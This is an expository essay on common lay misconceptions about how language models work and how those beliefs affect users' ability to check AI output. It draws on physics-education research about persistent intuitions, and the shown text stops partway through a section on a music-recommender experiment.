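# Correcting lay misconceptions about language models and what it does to user oversight

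## Language models, misconceptions about them, and user oversight

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one fragment at a time, how a given text will continue. Companies use these models to build chat assistants such as ChatGPT, coding tools, and agents that search the web or send email for users. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 49% of American adults use chatbots, based on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people.

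When the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, polled Americans on how tools like ChatGPT answer questions, 45% thought that the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% thought that it follows a script of prewritten responses. Neither describes how a language model works, though some products search the web before the model writes its answer.

Beliefs like these matter because the user is often the only person who looks at a model's work before it takes effect. Users who think the model looks up its answers in a database may trust its exact figures too much. They may also expect too little of the model, and give up on any unusual request, if they think it follows a script.

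### How a deployed model produces an answer

Developers train a language model long before any user types a question. They split a very large body of text into tokens, each of which may be a word or a piece of one. Models differ in how they split text; Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens* that the open model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four tokens for "Colosseum". Given a run of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that might follow. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that really came next, and adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make that token more probable. It does this by minimising cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the true next token. The penalty is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *p* is 0.01, so it is largest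 when the model gave the true next token a very low probability.

After this stage, a model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Developers therefore train it further on pairs of instructions and good responses, and on human judgements of which responses are better (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). Both steps change the same weights, which the developers then freeze. Chatting with the model does not change its weights, although a company may keep conversations and train a later model on them.

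When a user sends a question, the product combines it with the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the product has retrieved, and any notes it has kept about the user from earlier sessions. The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens.

The sequence passes through a stack of layers. Each layer refines a long list of numbers for every token, and a final step turns the last layer's numbers into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a simplified model might give "Rome" a probability of 0.8 and "ancient" 0.2. (A real model spreads some probability over many thousands of tokens.) The product's decoding policy then selects one token. A greedy policy always selects the most probable token, while a sampling policy draws one at random according to the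 probabilities. Sampling policies often adjust the probabilities first with a temperature setting *T*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the chance of "Rome" rises from 80% to 94%, and at *T* = 2 it falls to 67%.

Each run of the model produces one token. The software adds that token to the input and runs the model again, so a 300-token answer takes 300 runs. Lincroft and colleagues explain that each run can use only the weights and the text in the prompt.

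Some of a language model's output does not go directly to the user. When the output is a command, such as a search query, the surrounding software runs it and adds the result to the model's next input. An agent that books a flight uses the same loop, but with a payment form instead of a search engine. Products may also use filters that block certain inputs or answers.

The model itself does not look up a stored answer at any point in this sequence. *Puzzled By ChatGPT?* (2026), a jigsaw puzzle with teaching cards for the public, includes a card on the mistaken belief that it does. The card adds that a product can search outside the model, but the model's answer does not necessarily match the page that the search returns, which matters for anyone who checks sources.

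### Four distinctions

In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2026) bases a working model of these systems on four distinctions and attributes common errors to people overlooking one of them.

Next-token prediction describes how a language model was trained and what it computes on each run, but a deployed product can do things no one would expect from that description. Lin's example is GeneGPT, which connected an older OpenAI model, Codex, to the web interfaces of American genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark, where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

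The people using a model can matter as much as its tools. In a 2024 trial that Lin cites, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher than physicians with conventional resources, which was not a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the same control group. A later trial used the same cases but had the physician and the AI assess each case independently before the AI wrote a synthesis. Physicians' accuracy reached 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources. Lin attributes the gain to the workflow, which means that how the user works with the model is part of the system being evaluated.

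A language model learns a distribution of possible answers, and each answer it gives is one sample from that distribution, drawn under settings that the company chose. It is normal for a model to give different answers to the same question, and one impressive answer is weak evidence of how often later ones will be good.

Three kinds of memory differ in where the information is stored. Parametric memory is information in the model's weights. Contextual memory is information in the current input, and external memory is information the product stores outside the model and may insert into a later input.

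Finally, task competence differs from agency. Users can't conclude that a model has beliefs, desires or intentions because it translates a contract well, or that it will translate the contract badly because it lacks a human life.

### Misconceptions, folk theories and mental models

Writers on this subject use several terms for what users believe, often without distinguishing between them. A mental model is the picture of a system that a person uses to predict and explain its behaviour. A folk theory is an informal, often unspoken explanation of a technology that guides how people use it, and it may supply much of a person's mental model. A misconception is a single belief that leads its holder to a false prediction. Someone's mental model of ChatGPT can contain a folk theory ("it is a kind of search engine"), some accurate expectations from experience, and two or three misconceptions.

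Experts can hold folk theories too. Lin points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the speaker's sophistication. Researchers coined "stochastic parrots" as shorthand for a critique of scale, data sources and the harms of synthetic text. The phrase became a folk theory when people separated it from that argument and used it as a complete account of what language models are.

*How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which people's mental models of a chatbot shaped how they reacted when it produced nonsense. People with a computing background or long experience of language models expected such failures, so they read the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices did not expect them, and read the same kind of response as the chatbot acting on its own, which they found uncanny.

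Lin's six misconceptions each keep hold of something true.

| Belief | What is true in it | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Each run does predict a next token | Tools and further training extend what the deployed system can do |
| Models give the average of the internet | They learn from a vast body of human text | Bland answers largely reflect prompts, sampling settings and later training |
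| Models only repeat memorised text | They reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
| Models remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed in use, while some products store notes | What persists depends on the product's separate stores |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skill |
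| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without human-like minds | Neither slogan tells a user which tasks a model performs reliably |

Lin drew this list from claims in science, the media and policy, and did not count how many users hold each belief. The database answer in the Searchlight poll is closest to the third row, since both treat the model as a giant lookup table.

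Lin counts a claim as a misconception when it blurs one of the four distinctions and "invites a mistaken inference about the system at issue". A stricter definition is more useful for studying users, under which a belief is a misconception only if it yields a false prediction about what the deployed system will do. The database belief yields three false predictions: that the same question will always get the same answer, that rewording a question will not change the facts in the reply, and that a question with no entry will return no result. Under ordinary sampling, a model's answer can vary between attempts, rewording a question can change the content of the reply, and a question about something that does not exist can still get a fluent reply.

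Whether a belief about a language model is a misconception can depend on the product. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), a study of Microsoft Copilot users, participants most often pictured the model as a search engine that runs a web search on the prompt and summarises the results. That is close to how Copilot works, since it grounds its answers in Bing results. The same belief about a model with no search tool would lead people to expect things it can't do, such as report this morning's news. A researcher who marks "it searches the web" as wrong without asking which product the participant had in mind will therefore count some accurate beliefs as misconceptions.

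The stricter test also does not settle open disputes. Two people can disagree about whether a model "understands" a legal argument and still agree about every answer it will give, in which case neither holds a misconception in this sense. If one of them infers that a model which understands the argument will never contradict itself when the question changes slightly, anyone can test that prediction. Lin is less neutral, stating that current models lack human-like understanding, although the paper concludes that its framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand.

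The test leaves out some plain errors of fact, and for oversight it should. A user may be wrong about what a layer is, or how many weights a model has, and still predict the model's behaviour perfectly well.

### The user as overseer

Law and research usually treat oversight of AI as a job that an organisation gives to someone. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. In this account, an organisation has to designate people for the role and train them, so oversight never arises incidentally. In one of the paper's examples, software flags bleeding in head scans. The emergency doctor who uses the software is carrying out the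 medical task, and a senior radiologist who audits the decisions is providing oversight.

A person using a chat assistant has no senior expert to check its work, so they have to catch the mistakes themselves, as well as set the task and use the result, generally without training for any of it. User oversight here means what users do to keep a model's work sound: choosing what to delegate, checking output, approving or stopping actions, and correcting errors.

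Suppose a woman asks an agent to arrange a work trip. She decides whether to hand over the whole booking or only the search for flights. She checks the proposed times against her calendar. When the agent asks permission to pay, she approves or stops the payment, and if the hotel is in the wrong city, she has the agent change it. A false belief can lead to a mistake at any of these steps. If she assumes the agent still has last year's instruction about refundable fares, she may approve a ticket she would otherwise have questioned.

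Gaube and colleagues observe that to intervene, a user needs both the understanding to recognise when to act and enough control to carry the action out. Correcting a misconception can supply the understanding, but it does not give a user control over an agent that makes payments without her approval.

### Measuring reliance and judgement

Over-reliance means accepting a model's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses the same terms for people who take advice from an AI. A user who rejects everything never over-relies, so a fall in over-reliance cannot by itself show that users' judgement has improved.

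Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people tell signals from noise, separates the two things that a fall in over-reliance might mean. Let *H* be the share of right answers that a user accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* gives the point on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a given share of the area lies. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.9) is about 1.28 and *z*(0.2) is about −0.84.

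The formulas are based on the assumption that every answer gives the user some impression of how sound it is. Impressions of right and wrong answers follow overlapping bell curves of the same width, with a higher average for right answers. Discrimination, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, and is 0 for a user who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion, *c*, is how good an impression has to be before the user accepts the answer. It is negative for users who are generally ready to accept answers and positive for those who are generally ready to reject them.

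In a hypothetical example, a model gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and a user accepts 90% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. A general warning that AI makes mistakes lowers those shares to 70% and 40%. If the user instead learns something accurate about where the model fails, they still accept 90% of the right answers but only 20% of the wrong ones.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sound decisions out of 100 | *d′* | *c* |
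|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 72 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| After a warning | 56 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 68 | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| After real learning | 72 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 88 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The warning cut over-reliance by a third, which would look like a success in a study that measured only over-reliance. But the user now rejects 24 right answers instead of 8 and makes fewer sound decisions overall. The answers the user accepts are only slightly more reliable: 12 of 84 were wrong before the warning (14%) and 8 of 64 after it (12.5%). With real learning, 4 of 76 are wrong (about 5%). Discrimination also fell. If it had stayed at 1.03 while the user became cautious enough to accept only 70% of right answers, the user would have accepted about 31% of wrong answers, not 40%.

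The drop from 1.03 to 0.78 is weak evidence, though, because the standard error of one person's *d′* is about 0.3 with only 20 wrong answers. A study needs many users or many wrong answers to detect a change of that size.

Overall accuracy can be just as misleading. The user in the first row makes 80 sound decisions out of 100, as many as someone who accepts every answer without reading it. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues more generally that evaluations that measure only accuracy and agreement with the AI can miss a shift in the evidence threshold, the paper's term for *c*.

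The value of a shift in the criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The warning in the example keeps the user from accepting 4 wrong answers but also leads them to reject 16 right ones, so it helps overall only if accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may well be true for a drug dose, but it will not be true for a list of gift ideas. A rise in *d′* helps in both cases.

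Actual users also discriminate weakly between right and wrong AI answers. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting deepfake videos. They counted only the cases in which a person's own judgement differed from the AI's. People then adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These pooled rates give a *d′* of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63. Most of the systems were narrow classifiers, and only one dataset used a language model, an early version of ChatGPT, so the numbers may not carry over to current assistants. Still, the results show that under-reliance can be the larger problem, since people mostly kept to their first judgement even though the AI was right in 77% of all cases.

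How people could have improved depended on the task. In a test of spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and people on their own were 51% accurate. People could have done much better by accepting more of the AI's advice, even without getting better at telling when it was wrong. In a test of judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, and people already had little bias toward accepting or rejecting the AI's advice. Trusting it more or less would have helped little, and a substantial improvement would have required people to get better at telling when it was wrong.

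## Why intuitive misconceptions resist instruction

If users misjudge a language model's answers because they hold false beliefs about it, telling them how it works may not correct those beliefs. Physics teachers have long relied on this kind of explanation, and researchers have measured the results since about 1980. Many students pass a physics course, solve its problems correctly, and still explain everyday motion much as they did before.

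### Physics students who pass and keep their intuitions

In *Students' Preconceptions in Introductory Mechanics* (1982), the physics educator John Clement asked university students which forces, ignoring air resistance, act on a coin that has been tossed straight up and is halfway to its highest point.

The typical wrong answer is that two forces act on the coin as it rises, a large upward one from the throw and a smaller downward one from gravity. Carey (1986), in *Cognitive Science and Science Education*, reports that students think the coin rises because the upward force is greater, and falls once gravity is the greater force or the only one left. A physicist would draw only one force, gravity, pointing down. The hand stopped pushing when the coin left it, and the coin keeps rising only because it was already moving. In Newton's mechanics, a force is needed to change motion but not to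 maintain it. If the upward force were larger, the coin would speed up as it rose.

Three quarters of Clement's students drew the upward arrow, even though they had already studied mechanics. Medieval scholars called this imagined push impetus, a power that the thrower gives to the stone and that gradually runs out.

In *Naive Theories of Motion* (1983), the psychologist Michael McCloskey concluded that people develop a theory of motion from experience, and that it resembles physics before Newton. In one of his problems, a ball leaves a frictionless cliff at 50 miles per hour. It keeps its forward speed while it falls, so its path is a parabola. According to Carey, about a quarter of people drew a path that ended in a vertical drop, and explained that the forward force wears off and gravity takes over.

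Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes turned questions like these into a multiple-choice test, with students' most common mistakes as the wrong options. *The initial knowledge state of college physics students* (1985) reports students' scores before and after ordinary lecture courses. The average gain was only 14%, and it was the same under four professors with very different styles. One built his lectures around demonstrations and had won two teaching awards, while another was teaching the course for the first time and followed the book. Even students who earned an A averaged only about 75% on the test at the end of the course.

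Hestenes later revised the test with two high-school teachers. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) warn that students with only moderate scores on the revised test may still get good grades in physics, since many exam problems require little more than putting numbers into the right equation. Similarly, most of the students interviewed for Halloun and Hestenes (1985), *Common sense concepts about motion*, could recite Newton's laws on request but usually could not see how they applied to the question.

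These results are about conventional teaching, and more recent ones are less bleak. In *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, Robertson, Goodhew and Heron (2022) gave three of the classic questions to students at six American universities after the relevant lessons. For a question about a pendulum at the bottom of its swing, 63% of high-school seniors in a 1990 study had drawn a force in the direction of motion. Among the 429 students in the new sample, at most 14.5% did, with a range of 4.5% to 37% between courses. All the courses drew on research into how students learn physics, which may explain the difference, although Robertson and colleagues could not rule out that fewer students now hold the impetus belief before instruction. Hestenes and colleagues had also found much larger gains in classes that made students discuss and test their own ideas, so the misconception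 resists being told the right answer more than it resists teaching in general.

### Four explanations of the resistance

**Too little dissatisfaction with the old idea.** In *Accommodation of a Scientific Conception* (1982), George Posner, Kenneth Strike, Peter Hewson and William Gertzog compared students to scientists whose theory has run into problems. They proposed that people replace a central idea only if they are dissatisfied with it and find the new one intelligible, plausible and fruitful, meaning that it promises to explain further things. They interviewed students and instructors in a college course on Einstein's special relativity. Some students had learned Einstein's postulates but kept trying to reconcile them with their older belief that time is the same for everyone.

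People who see a result that contradicts their belief often don't become dissatisfied with the belief. They can doubt the observation, call it irrelevant, keep it mentally separate from the belief, or reinterpret it until it fits. Halloun and Hestenes describe a student who expected a ball released from a rotating arm to keep moving in a circle for a moment. After watching it follow a parabola, he maintained that it had still moved in a circle at first, too briefly for the naked eye to see. Most of the stubborn students eventually changed their minds in the interviews, but usually because the interviewer had led them to notice inconsistencies in their own arguments. This fits the idea that dissatisfaction matters, but it suggests that a surprising demonstration is a poor way to produce it.

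**Learners can fit new facts into an old framework.** Stella Vosniadou and William Brewer interviewed 60 American children in the first, third and fifth grades for *Mental Models of the Earth* (1992). Most of the children said that the Earth is round. But when asked questions whose answers they were unlikely to have memorised, such as where you would end up if you walked in a straight line for many days, only 23 consistently described a sphere with people living all over its surface. Twelve described a hollow ball with people on flat ground inside it, and eight described two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one that we live on.

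Vosniadou and Brewer call such blends synthetic models. The children held deep assumptions that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall, and they interpreted the new fact to fit them. In this account, a learner can sincerely accept a correct statement and still keep the belief it was meant to replace.

Part of the pattern may come from the questions. In *Adults' Representations of the Earth* (2007), Gavin Nobes and Georgia Panagiotaki gave similar tasks to adults. Many of the adults also gave answers that looked naive, apparently because they found the instructions ambiguous. The same problem can arise when researchers ask people what a chatbot "knows".

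**Fragments of intuition triggered by context.** Andrea diSessa doubts that most novices have anything as organised as a theory. His *Toward an Epistemology of Physics* (1993), which draws on interviews with students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes a large collection of small intuitions that people treat as needing no explanation, such as that more effort brings more result or that motion dies away on its own. He calls these phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. A p-prim is neither true nor false in itself, and errors arise when a situation triggers the wrong one. For example, covering the nozzle of a vacuum cleaner raises its pitch because the motor has less air to move and so spins faster, but most people conclude that the motor is working harder to overcome the blockage.

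The coin problem can work the same way. A student may correctly say that only gravity acts on the coin but then, when asked about the moment it stops at the top, decide that something must be balancing gravity there. The student adds an upward force because the question made them think of balance.

Halloun and Hestenes's data give diSessa considerable support. Of 478 students, 66% answered at least once as if a constant force produced a constant speed, but only 2% did so on every relevant question. The belief that a moving object needs an impetus was steadier, with 65% showing it at least once and 40% consistently. Context matters outside the classroom too. People often predict that a ball leaving a curved tube will continue to curve, but *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball, so written answers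 are an imperfect guide to what people will do.

Teachers who follow diSessa try to build on intuitions instead of removing them. In *Impetus-Like Reasoning as Continuous with Newtonian Physics*, Robertson, Goodhew and colleagues (2021) analysed 577 students' answers to the pendulum question. Some students wrote that a force keeps the ball moving, others that an earlier push set it moving, and others that it keeps moving because it already was. Robertson and colleagues arrange these answers as steps towards Newtonian physics and suggest that teachers have students compare them. Their argument is theoretical, and they were still developing and testing the teaching materials at the time.

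Some misconceptions yield to a simple correction, while others survive years of lessons. Michelene Chi argues in *Commonsense Conceptions of Emergent Processes* (2005) that the stubborn ones put a process into the wrong basic category. In a direct process, such as the heart pumping blood, some part acts on others in a sequence that leads to the result. In an emergent process, such as ink spreading through water, a pattern arises from many parts that all follow the same local rules, and none of them has a special role. Each ink molecule moves at random, and the ink spreads because more molecules happen to leave a crowded region than enter it. Students tend to say that the ink moves towards the clear water in order to even things out.

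Chi argues that many learners have no category for emergent processes, so they interpret each new fact about diffusion as if diffusion were a direct process. Correcting the facts one by one therefore changes little. In *The Case for Dynamic Models of Learners' Ontologies in Physics* (2010), Ayush Gupta, David Hammer and Edward Redish argue that categories are less rigid than this. They point out that physicists switch between categories, and speak of energy as a substance when it helps. On their view, a learner who seems to have the wrong category may be applying a useful way of talking in the wrong place.

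### Old beliefs that survive under new ones

In *Scientific Knowledge Suppresses but Does Not Supplant Earlier Intuitions* (2012), Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel tested whether students lose their old beliefs once they have learned the science. According to Scientific American, 150 college students judged whether 200 statements were true or false while the researchers recorded their speed and accuracy.

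In Shtulman's study, students judged statements about science. Intuition and science agreed on half of them, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", and disagreed on the other half, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun". Students were slower and less accurate when the two disagreed, as expected if they had to overcome an old belief to answer correctly. If learning had erased that belief, both kinds of statement should have been equally easy. In a news item from Occidental College, Shtulman concludes that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions".

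*Ghosts of Theories Past* (Shtulman and Valcarcel, 2011) reports an earlier version with 65 students. Across ten subjects, from fractions to evolution, the students were right about 84% of the time when intuition and science agreed and 63% of the time when they did not. They took an average of 3.3 seconds in the first case and 3.8 in the second. (The subject-by-subject averages imply a smaller gap, about a third of a second, but students were slower in the second case in all ten subjects.) The delay was still statistically significant in nine subjects when wrong answers were excluded. Excluding them matters because the students did no better than guessing on the counterintuitive statements in mechanics and evolution, so many of them may never have learned the science.

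A delay alone does not prove that people are suppressing an intuition, because statements that contradict intuition may simply be harder to judge. Seeing that 1/13 is greater than 1/30 takes longer than seeing that 12/13 is greater than 1/13, whatever a person used to believe about fractions. Shtulman and Valcarcel balanced the wording and length of the statements, but that does not remove this difference in difficulty.

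Shtulman and Young's *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (2024) reviews other evidence that strengthens the case for suppression. When adults correctly answer counterintuitive science questions, brain scans show more activity in regions associated with holding back a response. People with Alzheimer's disease, who lose some of their ability to hold back responses, fall back on intuitive explanations even when they have plenty of time. Expertise reduces the conflict between science and intuition but doesn't remove it. Professional biologists are slower to classify plants as alive than they are to classify animals as alive. In Shtulman and Harrington's *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan* (2016), the conflict still appeared in adults with an average age of 65, more than four decades after they had learned the science.

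Shtulman and Young also tested the effect of teaching by giving 138 students a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately, but no faster. Shtulman and Young had reasoned beforehand that teaching would improve both speed and accuracy if it let people bypass the intuition, but only accuracy if it helped them choose the scientific answer while the intuition still competed with it. The results fit the second possibility. For most purposes that is enough, since the students give the right answer, but they still need time and attention to do so.

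### Overrating how well one can explain a device

People also fail to look for a better explanation when they believe they already have one. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood devices such as a zip, a cylinder lock and a flush toilet. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell, and often fell further after a specific question about the mechanism.

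Rozenblit and Keil call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people had to name capital cities, retell the plot of a film or describe how to cook something, so general overconfidence does not account for the illusion. It was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people mistake what they could work out by looking at the device for an explanation they already know.

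A chat assistant shows the user almost no parts, which might limit this illusion, but many products now display a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model produces before or alongside its answer. If visible parts strengthen the illusion, a trace may make users more confident that they understand how the model reached its answer, whether or not they do. Rozenblit and Keil's findings on devices do not settle whether this happens, since the parts of a lock really do make it work.

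### The hidden mind in the programming language

Research on novice programmers is more closely related to language models. Roy Pea's *Language-Independent Conceptual "Bugs" in Novice Programming* (1986) describes errors that students made whichever programming language they were learning. Suppose the first line of a program tells the computer to print HELLO if SIZE equals 10, and later lines count SIZE up from 1 to 10. The computer checks the condition only once, before the counting starts. Some high-school students expected HELLO to appear when the count reached 10, as though the computer were keeping the first line in mind.

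Other students treated a program as if it knew the purpose of a drawing, or left out instructions that a human helper would have filled in. Pea traced all these errors to what he called the superbug, the assumption that the programming language contains a hidden mind that can interpret what the programmer means. Students had previously given instructions only to people, and they carried the assumption over from that experience. Like many folk theories, it went unspoken, so a student could follow it while denying that computers think.

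Pea's students got strict feedback from the computer, because a program that relied on a hidden mind usually failed or printed the wrong thing. A language model does fill in missing steps, correct spelling and guess at what the user wants, so someone who treats it as an interpreter of intentions will often get good results. The assumption fails when the answer depends on something the model never received. If a user asks an agent to book "the usual hotel" and the product has stored no note about it, the agent may ask which one, or it may book a plausible hotel that a user who assumes it knows has no reason to check.

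### What the explanations imply for teaching about language models

None of these researchers was studying language models, but their explanations imply different outcomes if someone tried to correct a user's belief, such as the belief that a chatbot looks up its answers in a database.

If Posner and his colleagues are right, showing this user one invented answer will not be enough, because the user can decide that the database contains a mistake. A teacher would need a result that a lookup cannot easily explain, such as several different answers to the same question in separate chats. The user would also need a new explanation that helps them in practice, for example by telling them when to ask a question twice.

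Vosniadou and Brewer's research suggests that the user may accept the sentence "it predicts the next word" but blend it with what they already believe. They might conclude that the model looks up which word usually comes next in its stored pages. Such a user would pass a quiz on what language models do and still expect quotations to be exact. To detect the blend, a researcher has to ask about a situation the lesson did not cover, as Vosniadou and Brewer did with the long walk.

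On diSessa's account, there may be no single belief to correct. The same person might treat the chatbot as a database when asking for a date and as a knowledgeable friend when asking for advice. An intuition such as "more effort brings more result", which diSessa calls a p-prim, could lead them to trust an answer because it is long or took the model a minute to produce. A lesson about invented dates would then do little to change how they judge advice, so a good teacher would have students practise the same point across several tasks.

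According to Chi's theory, misconceptions resist instruction when people place a concept in the wrong category. A language model's answer emerges from a very large number of small calculations, none of which contains or determines the answer by itself. Users who have no category for emergent processes must treat the model as either a store of records or an agent with intentions. When they learn that a chatbot has invented a court case, they may stop seeing it as a store of records and conclude that it lied. Chi's remedy would be to teach the idea of an emergent process first. Her theory fits language models less well than it fits ink spreading in water, because developers train a model towards a goal, and its components do not all play the same role.

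These accounts can conflict in ways that can be tested. If users have a coherent framework, a few well-chosen questions should reveal it, and their errors on different tasks should be consistent with one another. If they have fragments, their errors should change with the task and the wording. Researchers could settle this for language models as Halloun and Hestenes did for motion, by counting how many people apply a belief once and how many apply it every time.

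Shtulman's research has the most direct consequence for user oversight. A user who has learned that models do not look up their answers may still feel that an exact figure must have come from somewhere, and may act on that feeling when in a hurry. An agent that stops halfway through a task to ask for approval encourages haste, because the user wants the task finished and can approve it with one click. The old belief should therefore do the most damage when oversight matters most. An untimed quiz would not detect this problem, so a better test would measure how well people tell correct answers from incorrect ones (*d′*) while they accept or reject real answers under time pressure.

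Because of the illusion of explanatory depth, asking users how well they understand chatbots before and after a lesson is a poor way to evaluate the lesson. Their ratings could fall after a good lesson that shows them what they had failed to understand, and could rise after a smooth but shallow one.

### Where the analogy with physics breaks down

Physics students often believe that an object keeps moving only while something pushes it, because friction has stopped every box they have ever pushed across a floor once they stopped pushing. Halloun and Hestenes attribute the strength of students' beliefs to this long personal experience. ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, so people have had just a few years to form beliefs about chatbots in particular, and they may drop some of them as soon as someone corrects them. For example, a user who wrongly thinks that deleting a chat also deletes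 a separate stored note may need only one correction.

Other beliefs about chatbots come from earlier experience. People have used search engines for decades, so they naturally assume that a chatbot also looks up its answers in a database. The tendency to assume a mind behind fluent language rests on every conversation a person has ever had, and it may be as hard to correct as the belief in impetus. Misconceptions about language models are therefore unlikely to be equally resistant to instruction, and the physics research is most relevant to those that people bring from elsewhere.

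Language models also change. The laws governing Clement's coin do not, so a physics teacher can help students suppress an intuition without worrying that it will become true. Someone who learned in early 2023 that chatbots cannot search the web was right about most of them. Many products have since gained a search tool, and users who still hold that belief give up on requests that would succeed. If correcting a belief leaves a lasting habit of suppressing it, a successful lesson about a temporary weakness can cause under-reliance later. Teachers therefore have reason to focus on facts that change slowly, such as the difference between a model and the tools around it, and to put dates on the rest.

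Newton's mechanics has another advantage that an account of language models lacks. Hestenes and colleagues write that students overcome misconceptions only when something better is available to replace them, and Newton's mechanics is a compact, coherent theory that students can use to predict what the coin will do. "The model predicts one token at a time" is true, but it is not enough for a user to judge whether the third paragraph of a contract summary is wrong. By the standard of Posner and his colleagues, the correct explanation may be intelligible and plausible without being fruitful. A user who finds that it does not help with a decision has little reason to prefer it to thinking of the model as a database, which at least yields definite expectations.

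Physicists also agree on the answers. When Halloun and Hestenes checked their test, 11 graduate students all chose the same correct answer to every question. A comparable test for users would have to avoid the dispute over whether models understand and ask what a named product will do with a particular request on a given date. Someone would have to run each request many times to see how often the expected answer is right.

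## Whether a more accurate mental model makes a better overseer

A lesson that permanently corrects a user's misconception about a chat assistant will help them catch more of its mistakes only if the new belief changes what they check and those checks work.

### From belief to successful check

A tenant asks a chat assistant with no search tool to write a letter demanding his deposit back, and the letter cites a numbered section of a housing law. He has learned that a model writes exact references the same way as the rest of its text, without looking them up, so he expects the section number is more likely to be wrong than the polite opening paragraph. He therefore looks up the section on a government website and understands it well enough to see that it covers only commercial leases.

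This chain can break at any point. A true belief may be too general to help. "AI makes mistakes" applies equally to every sentence in the letter, so it doesn't help the tenant decide which to check first. He may know that references are a weak spot but not think of it while reading, especially if he is in a hurry and the letter sounds as if a lawyer wrote it. His old intuition about exact numbers may also survive the lesson, as the intuitions of Shtulman's science students did. He may wonder about the number but send the letter anyway, because looking it up takes ten minutes. Or he may find the right section and misunderstand it.

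Some invented numbers show how these losses compound. If a citation is wrong, the tenant might predict the problem half the time, and each of the three later steps (noticing the citation, looking it up and recognising the error) might succeed 70% of the time if he reaches it. He would then catch 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 17%, of wrong citations. A lesson that made him predict every problem would double this to about 34%, but he would still miss about two thirds of them. If he could not read legal text at all, he would not recognise any of the errors, so the lesson would not increase the number he catches.

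People can also catch errors without an accurate mental model, for example by looking up every citation out of habit. But an accurate mental model also helps users judge what they can safely leave unchecked. It can therefore improve their ability to tell errors from correct output (discrimination, *d′*), whereas general suspicion only makes them more willing to call any output wrong (a shift in the criterion, *c*).

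### Teaching people how a music recommender works

In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) report what they describe as the first experiment on how users' mental models affect their attempts to correct an AI system. They built an internet radio service called AuPair, which starts a station from one artist's name. Listeners could rate a song, say it was too mellow, or tell the station to prefer or avoid music that matched a certain word.

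The 62 participants were aged 18 to 35, and only one had any background in computer science. All had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls. A randomly chosen half then had 15 more minutes on how the software works, including how it extracts acoustic features from an audio file and how it uses the words people write about artists to decide which ones are similar. Users can apply this knowledge when steering the recommender. An unusual word such as "Merseybeat" works better than a common one such as "oldies" because it picks out fewer artists.

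Participants answered six questions after the tutorial and again five days later, after using AuPair at home. Each question gave a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles, and four actions that might achieve it. People gained more points for a right answer, and lost more for a wrong one, if they felt able to rule out the other options. The group with the extra lesson scored higher both times, and neither group's average changed significantly over the five days. Because the lesson was assigned at random, this is good evidence that a short explanation can give people a more accurate mental model that lasts at least five days.

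The evidence that the more accurate mental model helped people control their playlists is much weaker. No playlist is objectively correct, so Kulesza and colleagues asked people how satisfied they were and whether their adjustments had been worth the effort. Neither the group with the extra lesson nor people with higher test scores were significantly more satisfied.

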